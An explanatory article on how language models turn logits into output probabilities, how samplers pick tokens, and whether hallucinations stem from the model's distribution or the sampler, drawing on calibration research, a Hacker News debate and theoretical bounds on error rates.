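# Do a language model's output probabilities show when it does not know, and which false answers come from the sampler?

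## What are the model and the sampler, and what would it mean to blame one of them for a false answer?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any given text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate, much simpler procedure, the sampler, picks one piece and appends it to the text, and the network then computes new probabilities for what follows. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers this way, including the false ones. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination, though studies of short factual questions usually count every wrong answer as one.

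Because the model assigns probabilities and the sampler picks from them, people can disagree about which one causes false answers. Suppose the training text didn't include a certain person's birthday. The model might then spread its probabilities over the whole calendar, correctly reflecting that it doesn't know the date, but the user would see only the one date the sampler picked. If this is what usually happens, a better way of using the probabilities could prevent many false answers without changing the model. But if the model often gives a false answer a high probability, the fault is in the model, and a new sampler won't fix it.

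### From a question to an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly take one token each. Other languages take more tokens per word. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Suppose a language model is asked which river is the longest in Europe: (A) the Volga, (B) the Danube, (C) the Ural or (D) the Dnieper. The network receives the question as a string of tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but for simplicity we will assume that only the four letters matter and that their logits are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.

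Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Here the four results are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 12.76, so the probabilities are about 58, 21, 13 and 8%. These probabilities are called the output distribution. Since e to any power is greater than zero, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes tokens that could not realistically continue the text.

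The sampler then picks a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this step with a dart and a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Plain random sampling throws the dart and picks the token whose piece it hits, so it picks A 58 times in 100. Greedy decoding skips the dart and always picks the token with the longest piece, which is A.

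Temperature changes the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. The sampler divides each logit z by a number T and then applies softmax, so token i gets the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The four options get 83, 11, 4 and 2% at T = 0.5 and 41, 25, 19 and 15% at T = 2, and changing T doesn't change their order. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, the probabilities of all tokens become equal.

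Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only A and B remain, at 73% and 27%. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9, A and B total only 79% before rescaling, so C is kept too, and the three probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. Top-p sampling keeps more tokens when the distribution is flatter.

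The Volga is the longest of the four rivers, so A is correct. But the model could give the same four probabilities for a question where the most probable option is false, such as the capital of Australia, with Sydney as A and Canberra as B. The sampler's settings would then affect the answers to the two questions quite differently.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Chance of a false answer if A is right | Chance of a false answer if B is right |
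|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, T = 1 | 58% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 42% | 79% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 17% | 89% |
| Temperature 2 | 41% | 25% | 19% | 15% | 59% | 75% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0 | 37% | 77% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes errors about the river and adds errors about the capital. This partly explains why two surveys give opposite accounts of the sampler's part in hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists the randomness of sampling as a cause, and greedy decoding as the way to keep the risk low. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low temperature among the causes, because it says they reinforce the dominant association whether or not it is true. Each account fits one of the last two columns.

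An answer longer than one token takes one round per token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 44%. After the sampler appends "all", the network computes a new distribution, in which "the" has 77%. The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product of the two, about 34%. Each token the sampler picks becomes part of the input for all later ones. If the sampler draws B on the river question and an explanation follows, the network computes the probabilities for the explanation's tokens from a text that already gives the Danube as the answer.

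### Measures of doubt

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A distribution with all its probability on one option has zero entropy, and one with 25% on each of four options has 2 bits, the most that four options allow. The river distribution has 1.6 bits, and a flat distribution over 365 dates has 8.5 bits.

Temperature also changes the entropy. With the same logits, the river distribution has about 0.9 bits at T = 0.5 and 1.9 bits at T = 2. The probabilities before the sampler rescales them are therefore a better measure of the model's doubt.

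Entropy needs no answer key. To find out whether the doubt is justified, researchers have to compare the probabilities with the truth over many questions, and the first property they look for is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. (Confidence here usually means the probability of the chosen answer.)

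Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

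A different measure, the AUROC, depends only on how a score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers can use the AUROC to compare different kinds of signals. For example, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) splits uncertainty into parts that come from the input, the model's knowledge and decoding, and reports an AUROC for each part as a predictor of wrong answers.

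A model can score well on either measure and poorly on the other. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of three answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where the first two are right and the third is wrong. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because both right answers rank above the wrong one, but the ECE, with each answer in its own bin, is 0.23. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) has the opposite case, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5. A model would get these scores if it put 25% on every option of every question and got a quarter of them right. Its probabilities would match its accuracy on average but would not help identify which answers to distrust.

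### The claim that the sampler hallucinates

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces false answers to training and grading that reward guesses. In its opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

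In simianwords's thread *Why language models hallucinate* on the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter named kingstnap called the paper deeply wrong on one point: "The model head doesn't hallucinate. The sampler does." (The head is the network's last layer, which computes the logits.) Kingstnap argued that when a model doesn't know a birthday, its output distribution gives every day of the year equal probability, and when it doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, the distribution gives each option 25%. On this view, the distribution is the correct response to a question the model cannot answer, and the falsehood arises when the sampler randomly draws one item from it.

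kingstnap's comment makes a factual claim, that ignorance shows up as a flat distribution, and a judgment about blame. One can be right and the other wrong. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate of a base model (one trained only to predict text) as the probability that a response drawn from its distribution is false. By that definition, a model that gives equal probability to all 365 days of the year, when only one is correct, already has an error rate of 364/365. For kingstnap, there is no error until someone samples from that distribution.

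Part of this is a disagreement about words. There is no statement to be true or false until something picks tokens from the distribution. If that were enough to blame the sampler for every false answer, we would also have to credit it for every true one. The factual claim is more interesting because it can be tested by measurement, but kingstnap offered only the two illustrations. Three replies in the thread disputed the claim, also without data.

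According to one reply, some questions visibly split the model's answers, but others produce the same wrong answer repeatedly because the network has associated the question with a similar one. In the reply's example, the model puts 93% on B, and B is wrong. Greedy decoding would pick B every time, and a random draw would pick it 93 times in 100. If the other answers shared the remaining 7% equally, the entropy would be only about half a bit, so the distribution would show no sign of ignorance. But one such case is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 7 of every 100 answers it gives at 93%. The objection becomes serious if confident answers are false much more often than that, or if confident false answers make up a large share of all the false answers people meet.

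Another reply said that only an ideal base model, with unlimited, true and unbiased training data, would give every date equal probability as an unknown person's birthday. A real model picks up biases from its data. If many famous people named James were born in January, the January dates become more probable for every unknown James. This objection seems weak by itself, because such a bias might raise a date from about 0.3% to 1 or 2%, which would leave the distribution very spread out. It does show that repetition is poor evidence of knowledge, since greedy decoding would return the same slightly favoured date on every attempt. The reply's second objection is stronger. Developers turn base models into assistants by further training, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its outputs. The commenter argued that the probabilities then no longer measure certainty, because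 the training no longer aims to model text.

The remaining, most general reply was that researchers have studied calibration in language models of all sizes, and the models are generally not well calibrated. Even if true, this would refute only the strong form of kingstnap's claim, that the percentages mean what they appear to mean. As the three-answer example shows, badly calibrated probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly. Miscalibration can also be easy to correct. Guo and colleagues, who worked with image and document classifiers, found that dividing all logits by one well-chosen temperature was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, and this doesn't change any of the networks' top choices. A weaker claim, that wrong answers tend to come with flatter distributions than right ones, could be true despite considerable miscalibration, and can be tested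 with the AUROC.

### Three ways to blame the sampler

The charge against the sampler can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the model gives the right answer the most probability, but the sampler makes an unlucky draw and picks another. This happens 42 times in 100 on the river question at a temperature of 1. With a full vocabulary, the sampler can also draw from a large number of very improbable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* attributes incoherent text to this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which are each improbable but together too likely. The risk grows with the length of the answer. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one token from it. Greedy decoding removes unlucky draws, and low temperature and truncation make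 them rarer.

When a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the sampler is not necessarily to blame. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered with the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes with the wrong one, G12D. They use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed decides them, and not for errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. The wrong answers were bad luck if G12C had 90% of the probability, but if each variant had about half, neither was clearly more probable and the sampler did not miss a favored answer. Telling these cases apart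 requires the probabilities themselves or many samples, because a single wrong reply is possible in both.

A second kind of failure can occur without randomness. The sampler chooses one token at a time, and picking the most probable token at each step may miss the most probable whole answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. The answer ab has a probability of 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has zero. (These add up to 0.90, a slip that does not affect the comparison.) The most probable answer is ab, but the first token is b with probability 0.50 and a with probability 0.40, so greedy decoding starts with b and ends on an answer with probability 0.25.

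Lowering the temperature does not help here. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the probability of each first token before rescaling, which gives a weight of 0.16 to a and 0.25 to b. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would instead favor a, with a weight of 0.16 for answers that begin with a and 0.125 for those that begin with b. A lower temperature sharpens each choice of token without accounting for how the probability divides among later tokens. Zenn and Geiping (2026) likewise point out in *When are likely answers right?* that truncation rules that work one token at a time generally do not sample the most probable sequences.

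Wording can have a similar effect. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for limited probability. Suppose both names are correct answers to a question, and a model gives 30% to "computer", 25% to "PC" and 35% to "typewriter". Greedy decoding returns "typewriter", while a random draw from these probabilities would give a correct answer 55% of the time.

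In these cases it is fair to say that the sampler missed the answer the model favoured. But finding that answer helps only if it is true, and Zenn and Geiping report that decoding methods that reach more probable sequences are not reliably more accurate.

Both of kingstnap's illustrations belong to a third kind, the forced answer. The model favours no option, so choosing the token differently can't make the answer more accurate. With 25% on each option, every rule in the table is wrong three times in four, and with equal probability on every day of the year, every rule is wrong 364 times in 365. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares false answers in general to the guesses of a pupil who fills in every blank because a wrong answer scores no lower than an empty one. On this account, training rewards right guesses and does not penalise wrong ones.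 This describes the first stage of training only loosely, because the loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Putting probability on wrong tokens therefore raises the loss, and the best policy under uncertainty is to spread probability in proportion to how likely each token is. The pupil's incentive fits right-or-wrong grading much better, where "I don't know" scores zero and a guess may score one.

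The sampler could have declined to answer instead of giving a date. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and any of the usual sampling rules will produce it if the network gives it enough probability. The prompt about Kalai's birthday left room to decline, and all three responses gave dates anyway. Three responses are a small sample, but they suggest that the network put little probability on declining. An even spread of probability over dates and a low probability of "I don't know" are both properties of the output distribution, and the second is hard to blame on the sampler.

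The alternative is a rule outside the network that checks the distribution and withholds the answer when the distribution is too flat. With a threshold of 50% for the most probable option, the rule would allow the Volga and withhold an answer when each option has 25%. It would also allow Sydney, at 58%, and the wrong answer B, at 93%.

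## Do a base model's probabilities match how often it is right?

Base models give kingstnap's claim its best chance, because their training has a single aim, predicting text.

### Why predicting text favors calibration

The loss in this training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, is called log loss. Suppose that 70% of the sentences with a certain beginning continue with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". If the model gives "tea" a probability of q and "coffee" the rest, its average loss in bits is −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q). This is 1.00 at q = 0.5, 0.88 at 0.7, 1.10 at 0.9 and 2.00 at 0.99. The loss is lowest at 0.7, the true frequency. For any frequencies and any number of options, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Overconfidence adds more loss on the "coffee" sentences than it removes on the "tea" sentences. A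 test that only checked the model's top choice would give the same score to every q above 0.5, so it would not discourage overconfidence.

The 70% is a frequency in text, though, not a probability of truth. If 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital named Sydney, a model would get the lowest loss by giving Sydney a probability of 70%. Log loss favors calibration about facts only to the extent that the texts are correct.

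A low loss on the training text also doesn't guarantee calibration on new text. Image classifiers, for example, are sometimes severely overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how they are trained. Their developers care about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on new images rises, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

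### Multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that language models of the time, such as Google's T5, answered many questions correctly but tended to be poorly calibrated. Further training on sets of candidate answers improved their calibration, as did using several phrasings of each answer.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported much better calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and from four other tests. The prompt labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They computed the ECE from ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

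In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a logic test that was hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. This supports kingstnap's 25% illustration, because a model that often picks the wrong option can be calibrated only if its probabilities are correspondingly low.

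The format matters because different wordings of an answer would otherwise compete for probability. With lettered options, each answer is one token and the model only has to compare a few concrete answers. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and 20 solved examples did not fix this. "None of the above" is a claim that can be false, unlike "I don't know", but the result suggests that the models were better at comparing answers than at rejecting all of them.

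They had similar trouble judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had the models answer open questions, then showed them one of their answers and measured the probability they gave to "True". This probability was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without solved examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples.

### Calibration on meanings

Most answers are longer than one letter, which makes token probabilities harder to interpret. A model asked for the capital of France can begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probability of "It's" doesn't measure its confidence in Paris. Small errors also compound. If a model gives 95% to each of ten successive tokens whose true frequency is 90%, it gives the whole string a probability of about 60%, while the true frequency is about 35%.

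Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple therefore measure calibration on the meanings of answers. They draw 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and group those that mean the same, using text matching or another language model. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the model's answer counts as Paris, with a semantic confidence of 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Only the most common answer counts, so a single unlucky draw cannot produce an error on this measure.

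Next-token training doesn't group answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its top answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every wording of each top answer by 0.64 and rescaling would bring its confidence down to 60% and lower its loss by about 0.03 bits per question.

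Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no correction of this type, at any level of confidence, would lower its loss. They then assume that training a base model leaves no easily learned correction unused, so the argument depends on which corrections are easy. A model that writes token by token has to start lowering the probability of all Paris-type answers at the first token. It can do this if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings, even if it does not know which answer is right. They prove the equivalence in full but prove only weaker statements for the remaining steps, so they call the mechanism a conjecture.

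If the conjecture holds, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, because such training no longer minimizes log loss. Calibration should fail when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its final answer before doing the work.

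To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for math, with its reasoning.

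Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they tested multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the two results don't conflict. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

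Chain of thought unexpectedly made the base models underconfident on math. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was well below 100%, so a user who drew only one sample would often get a wrong answer. These errors do come from the sampler, but they occur on problems that the model can solve.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on to five Qwen base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. Predictions and calibration were both poor for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The 15 data points come from one model family and one dataset, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong.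 The main result is much broader, though it too covers only four datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions and so don't resemble a fair sample of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but with lettered options.

### How many false answers can be confident ones?

Few of a calibrated model's confident answers are false, but those few can still make up most of its false answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 900 easy questions with 90% confidence and 100 hard ones with 25% confidence. It gets 90 of the easy questions and 75 of the hard ones wrong, so it gives more than half of its false answers with 90% confidence.

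On hard questions, a calibrated model gives few of its false answers with high confidence. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so if it gets 10% of the questions right, at most 11% of its answers can have a confidence of 90% or higher. At most a tenth of those answers are wrong, or about 1% of all answers, compared with the 90% that are wrong overall. So kingstnap's factual claim is roughly right for base models that answer hard factual questions directly. Nearly all their false answers must come from distributions in which no answer dominates, though these need not be completely flat.

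### Why calibrated models give false answers

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that a base model's false answers follow from calibration itself, even if every training text is true. Their proof links generating a true text to judging whether a given text is true.

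Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. Training texts come from a distribution p that contains only valid texts, and the model has its own distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ puts on E. In the judging task, half the test items are random texts from p and half are random members of E, all equally likely. Any language model can serve as the judge. An item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and as false otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items that this rule misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

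err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under p̂ and their total probability under p.

The proof treats the judge's mistakes above and below the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge is also wrong about valid texts below the threshold. If these texts make up a share b of p, a calibrated model also places about b of its probability below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to false texts.

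Log loss keeps δ small, for much the same reason as in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument. If the total probability of the texts above the threshold were too high, scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss, and if it were too low, scaling them up would. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

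As an example of what the bound covers, suppose that p always gives a certain person's true date of birth, but no text in the training sample happened to include it. There are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". The table compares three models.

| The model's distribution | err | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 on each date | 99.7% | 50% | 0 | 99.5% |
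| 100% on one wrong date | 100% | 50.1% | 1 | below 0 |
| 100% on "I don't know" | 0 | 50% | 1 | below 0 |

For the flat distribution, the bound almost equals the true error rate. In kingstnap's other example, which has four options and no way to abstain, the bound puts the error rate at 67% or more, and the true rate is 75%. But the bound is useless for the model that is certain of a wrong date. The theorem explains why a calibrated model errs when it has not learned a fact, but confident errors need other explanations, such as false training text.

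A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated. In general, a model can avoid errors about facts it cannot learn only if its miscalibration, δ, is large. This is why Kalai and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not hallucinate.

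### Facts that appear once

The same theory can be used to estimate how many facts a base model lacks. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Suppose ten birthday notices mention Einstein four times, Marie Curie three times and three other people once each. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next notice is about someone new is the share of notices whose subject appeared exactly once, which here is 3 in 10.

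Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in other facts would reveal. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate in this case is at most about 20.1%, so the singleton rate is close to the best that calibration allows.

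The bound holds even if the model has memorized every fact it saw only once, because the number of such facts indicates how many similar facts it never saw. Training texts mention capital cities over and over, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Most publications appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

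Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they could control. They trained very simple models, which predict each entry in a film record from the entry before it, on samples of 10,000 records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it, so an increase in false records of less than 100 points is consistent with the theory.

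Miao and Kearns then made models less calibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, and in the last stage of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements in the biographies it wrote fell by roughly 40%, but its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same. This makes sense because the model could reduce falsehoods in freely written biographies by writing more often about people it had learned well, but it could not switch to another person when asked for someone's birthday. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased the false statements, and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%.

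### What the sampler can change

When a model's distribution over 365 days is flat (8.5 bits of entropy), every way of picking a date has the same 0.27% chance of being right. Suppose a rule picks day d with probability r_d. If everything the model has learned leaves all days equally likely, the rule is right with probability Σ r_d × 1/365. The r_d add up to 1, so the result is 1/365 for random sampling, greedy decoding and a rule that always answers 1 January.

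Partial knowledge barely improves this. If the model had learned only that the birthday fell in autumn, its probability would be spread evenly over 91 days. The entropy would be 6.5 bits, and a date would be right 1.1% of the time. "In autumn" would always be right, but the model would have to write a different sentence to give that answer, not just choose a better date.

The theory partly supports kingstnap. The theorem measures the probability a model puts on false answers, which leads to a false statement only when an answer is drawn. It also assumes plain random sampling, and other rules can do better. Suppose a model is calibrated on every option and gives the 58, 21, 13 and 8% of the river example on many questions. Greedy decoding gets 58% of them right, while random sampling gets 40%, the sum of the squared probabilities. Greedy decoding therefore avoids 18 of the 60 errors that random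 sampling makes per 100 questions. It avoids none on questions where each option has 25%. So the sampler causes some of a calibrated model's errors, but none of those in kingstnap's two examples, as long as the model has to choose one of the dates or options.

In the setting of the singleton theorem, some training texts answer a question and others decline to, and a calibrated model reproduces that proportion whether or not it has learned the fact. Suppose 95% of the texts give a date and 5% amount to "I don't know". A model that has not learned the date would ideally put 5% on "I don't know" and spread 95% evenly over the calendar, about 0.26% per day. Random sampling would then give a false date almost 95% of the time. Greedy decoding doesn't help if dates begin with the month, because a month of 31 days has 8% as a first token and "I" has only 5%. Picking the most probable complete answer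 would prevent the false statement, though it wouldn't recover the birthday, because "I don't know" has 5% and no single date comes near that. This rule would stop working if a bias in the training text raised one date to 6%.

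## How is uncertainty read from the probabilities of possible answers?

kingstnap's claim is about answers, but a model computes probabilities for tokens. To test the claim, researchers have to turn token probabilities into a measure of doubt about an answer. This is fairly simple when the answer is one of four letters and harder when it is a sentence.

### Option letters

For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually write a prompt that labels the options A to D and tells the model to reply with a letter only. They then take the four letters' logits for the first token of the reply and apply softmax to those four alone, as *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) did with 18 models. This gives the same result as dividing each letter's probability in the full distribution by the total for the four letters. If the letters have 36, 12, 8 and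 4%, their total is 60%, and the rescaled probabilities are 60, 20, 13 and 7%. When a reply starts with other words, such as "The answer is B", researchers have to read the logits at the later step where the letter appears.

Three numbers can summarize the rescaled distribution: the top probability, the margin between the first and second options, and the entropy. If the four options have probabilities of 26, 25, 25 and 24%, the top probability is 26%, the margin is one percentage point and the entropy is about 2.0 bits, the maximum for four options. If they have probabilities of 3, 93, 2 and 2%, the top probability is 93%, the margin is 90 points and the entropy is about 0.5 bits. Greedy decoding shows the user a single letter in both cases, so the user can't see this difference.

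The three measures don't always agree. If a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, the top probability is 50%, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1 bit. If it instead gives four answers probabilities of 50, 17, 17 and 16%, the top probability is the same, but the margin is 33 percentage points and the entropy is 1.8 bits. The second case is more uncertain by entropy but less uncertain by margin.

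### What distorts the letter probabilities

Rescaling hides how much probability the letters originally had. A model tuned for conversation might put 90% on openings such as "The" and "Sure" and 10% on the four letters. If B has 9.3%, it has 93% after rescaling, but that figure applies only to the one reply in ten that starts with a letter, and the other nine may give a different answer.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. The two differed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51% for Llama 2 7B. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B was 41% by its written answers and 35% by its first tokens. It refused every question in the subject of moral scenarios, although its letter probabilities still gave an answer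 each time. In a separate test with opinion questions, the prompt contained a formatting example ending in "Answer: C", and C became the most probable first token of Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time. These models date from 2023, and the larger ones had lower mismatch rates, so current models may well have lower rates too.

One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model, for example "The correct answer is", so that a letter is the natural next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that this lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 0.206 to 0.129, as measured by a variant of the ECE. Many vocabularies also contain one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that treating the space and the letter as one token consistently improved results,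 and that this mattered more than the order of the options.

A model can also favor an answer letter regardless of the option beside it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced most of this bias to the letters themselves. A preference for certain positions in the list contributed less and varied between models and tasks. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question but gives A 70% and the other three letters 10% each. The entropy of 1.4 bits looks like moderate confidence, but it reflects only the bias toward A.

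Shuffling the options shows whether the high probability follows an option or its letter. The researcher asks the question four times, moving every option along by one place each time so that it appears once beside each letter, and then averages the probabilities each option received. In the example, every option averages 25%, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. If the model instead gives 93% to the same option whatever its letter, that option's average stays at 93%. Using every possible order would take 24 prompts instead of four. When the logits are unavailable, a majority vote over the orders can replace the average, as in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026). Shuffling does not expose a false answer if the model gives it the highest probability in every order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence stayed at 0.65 or higher in such cases.

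*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* also describes a correction called PriDe, which takes less computation and needs no answer key. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small number of questions with shuffled options, then removes that preference from the remaining questions. Suppose the estimated preference is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, and a new question gets 40, 40, 10 and 10%. Dividing each probability by the preference for its letter gives 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which rescale to 25, 50, 12.5 and 12.5%. After the correction, the model favors the option labeled B, which had been tied with A.

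Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the effect in newer models. They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared accuracy. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning |
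|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is much smaller in the larger models, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not probabilities, so their figures don't reflect any bias too weak to change the chosen option, though it would still distort the entropy.

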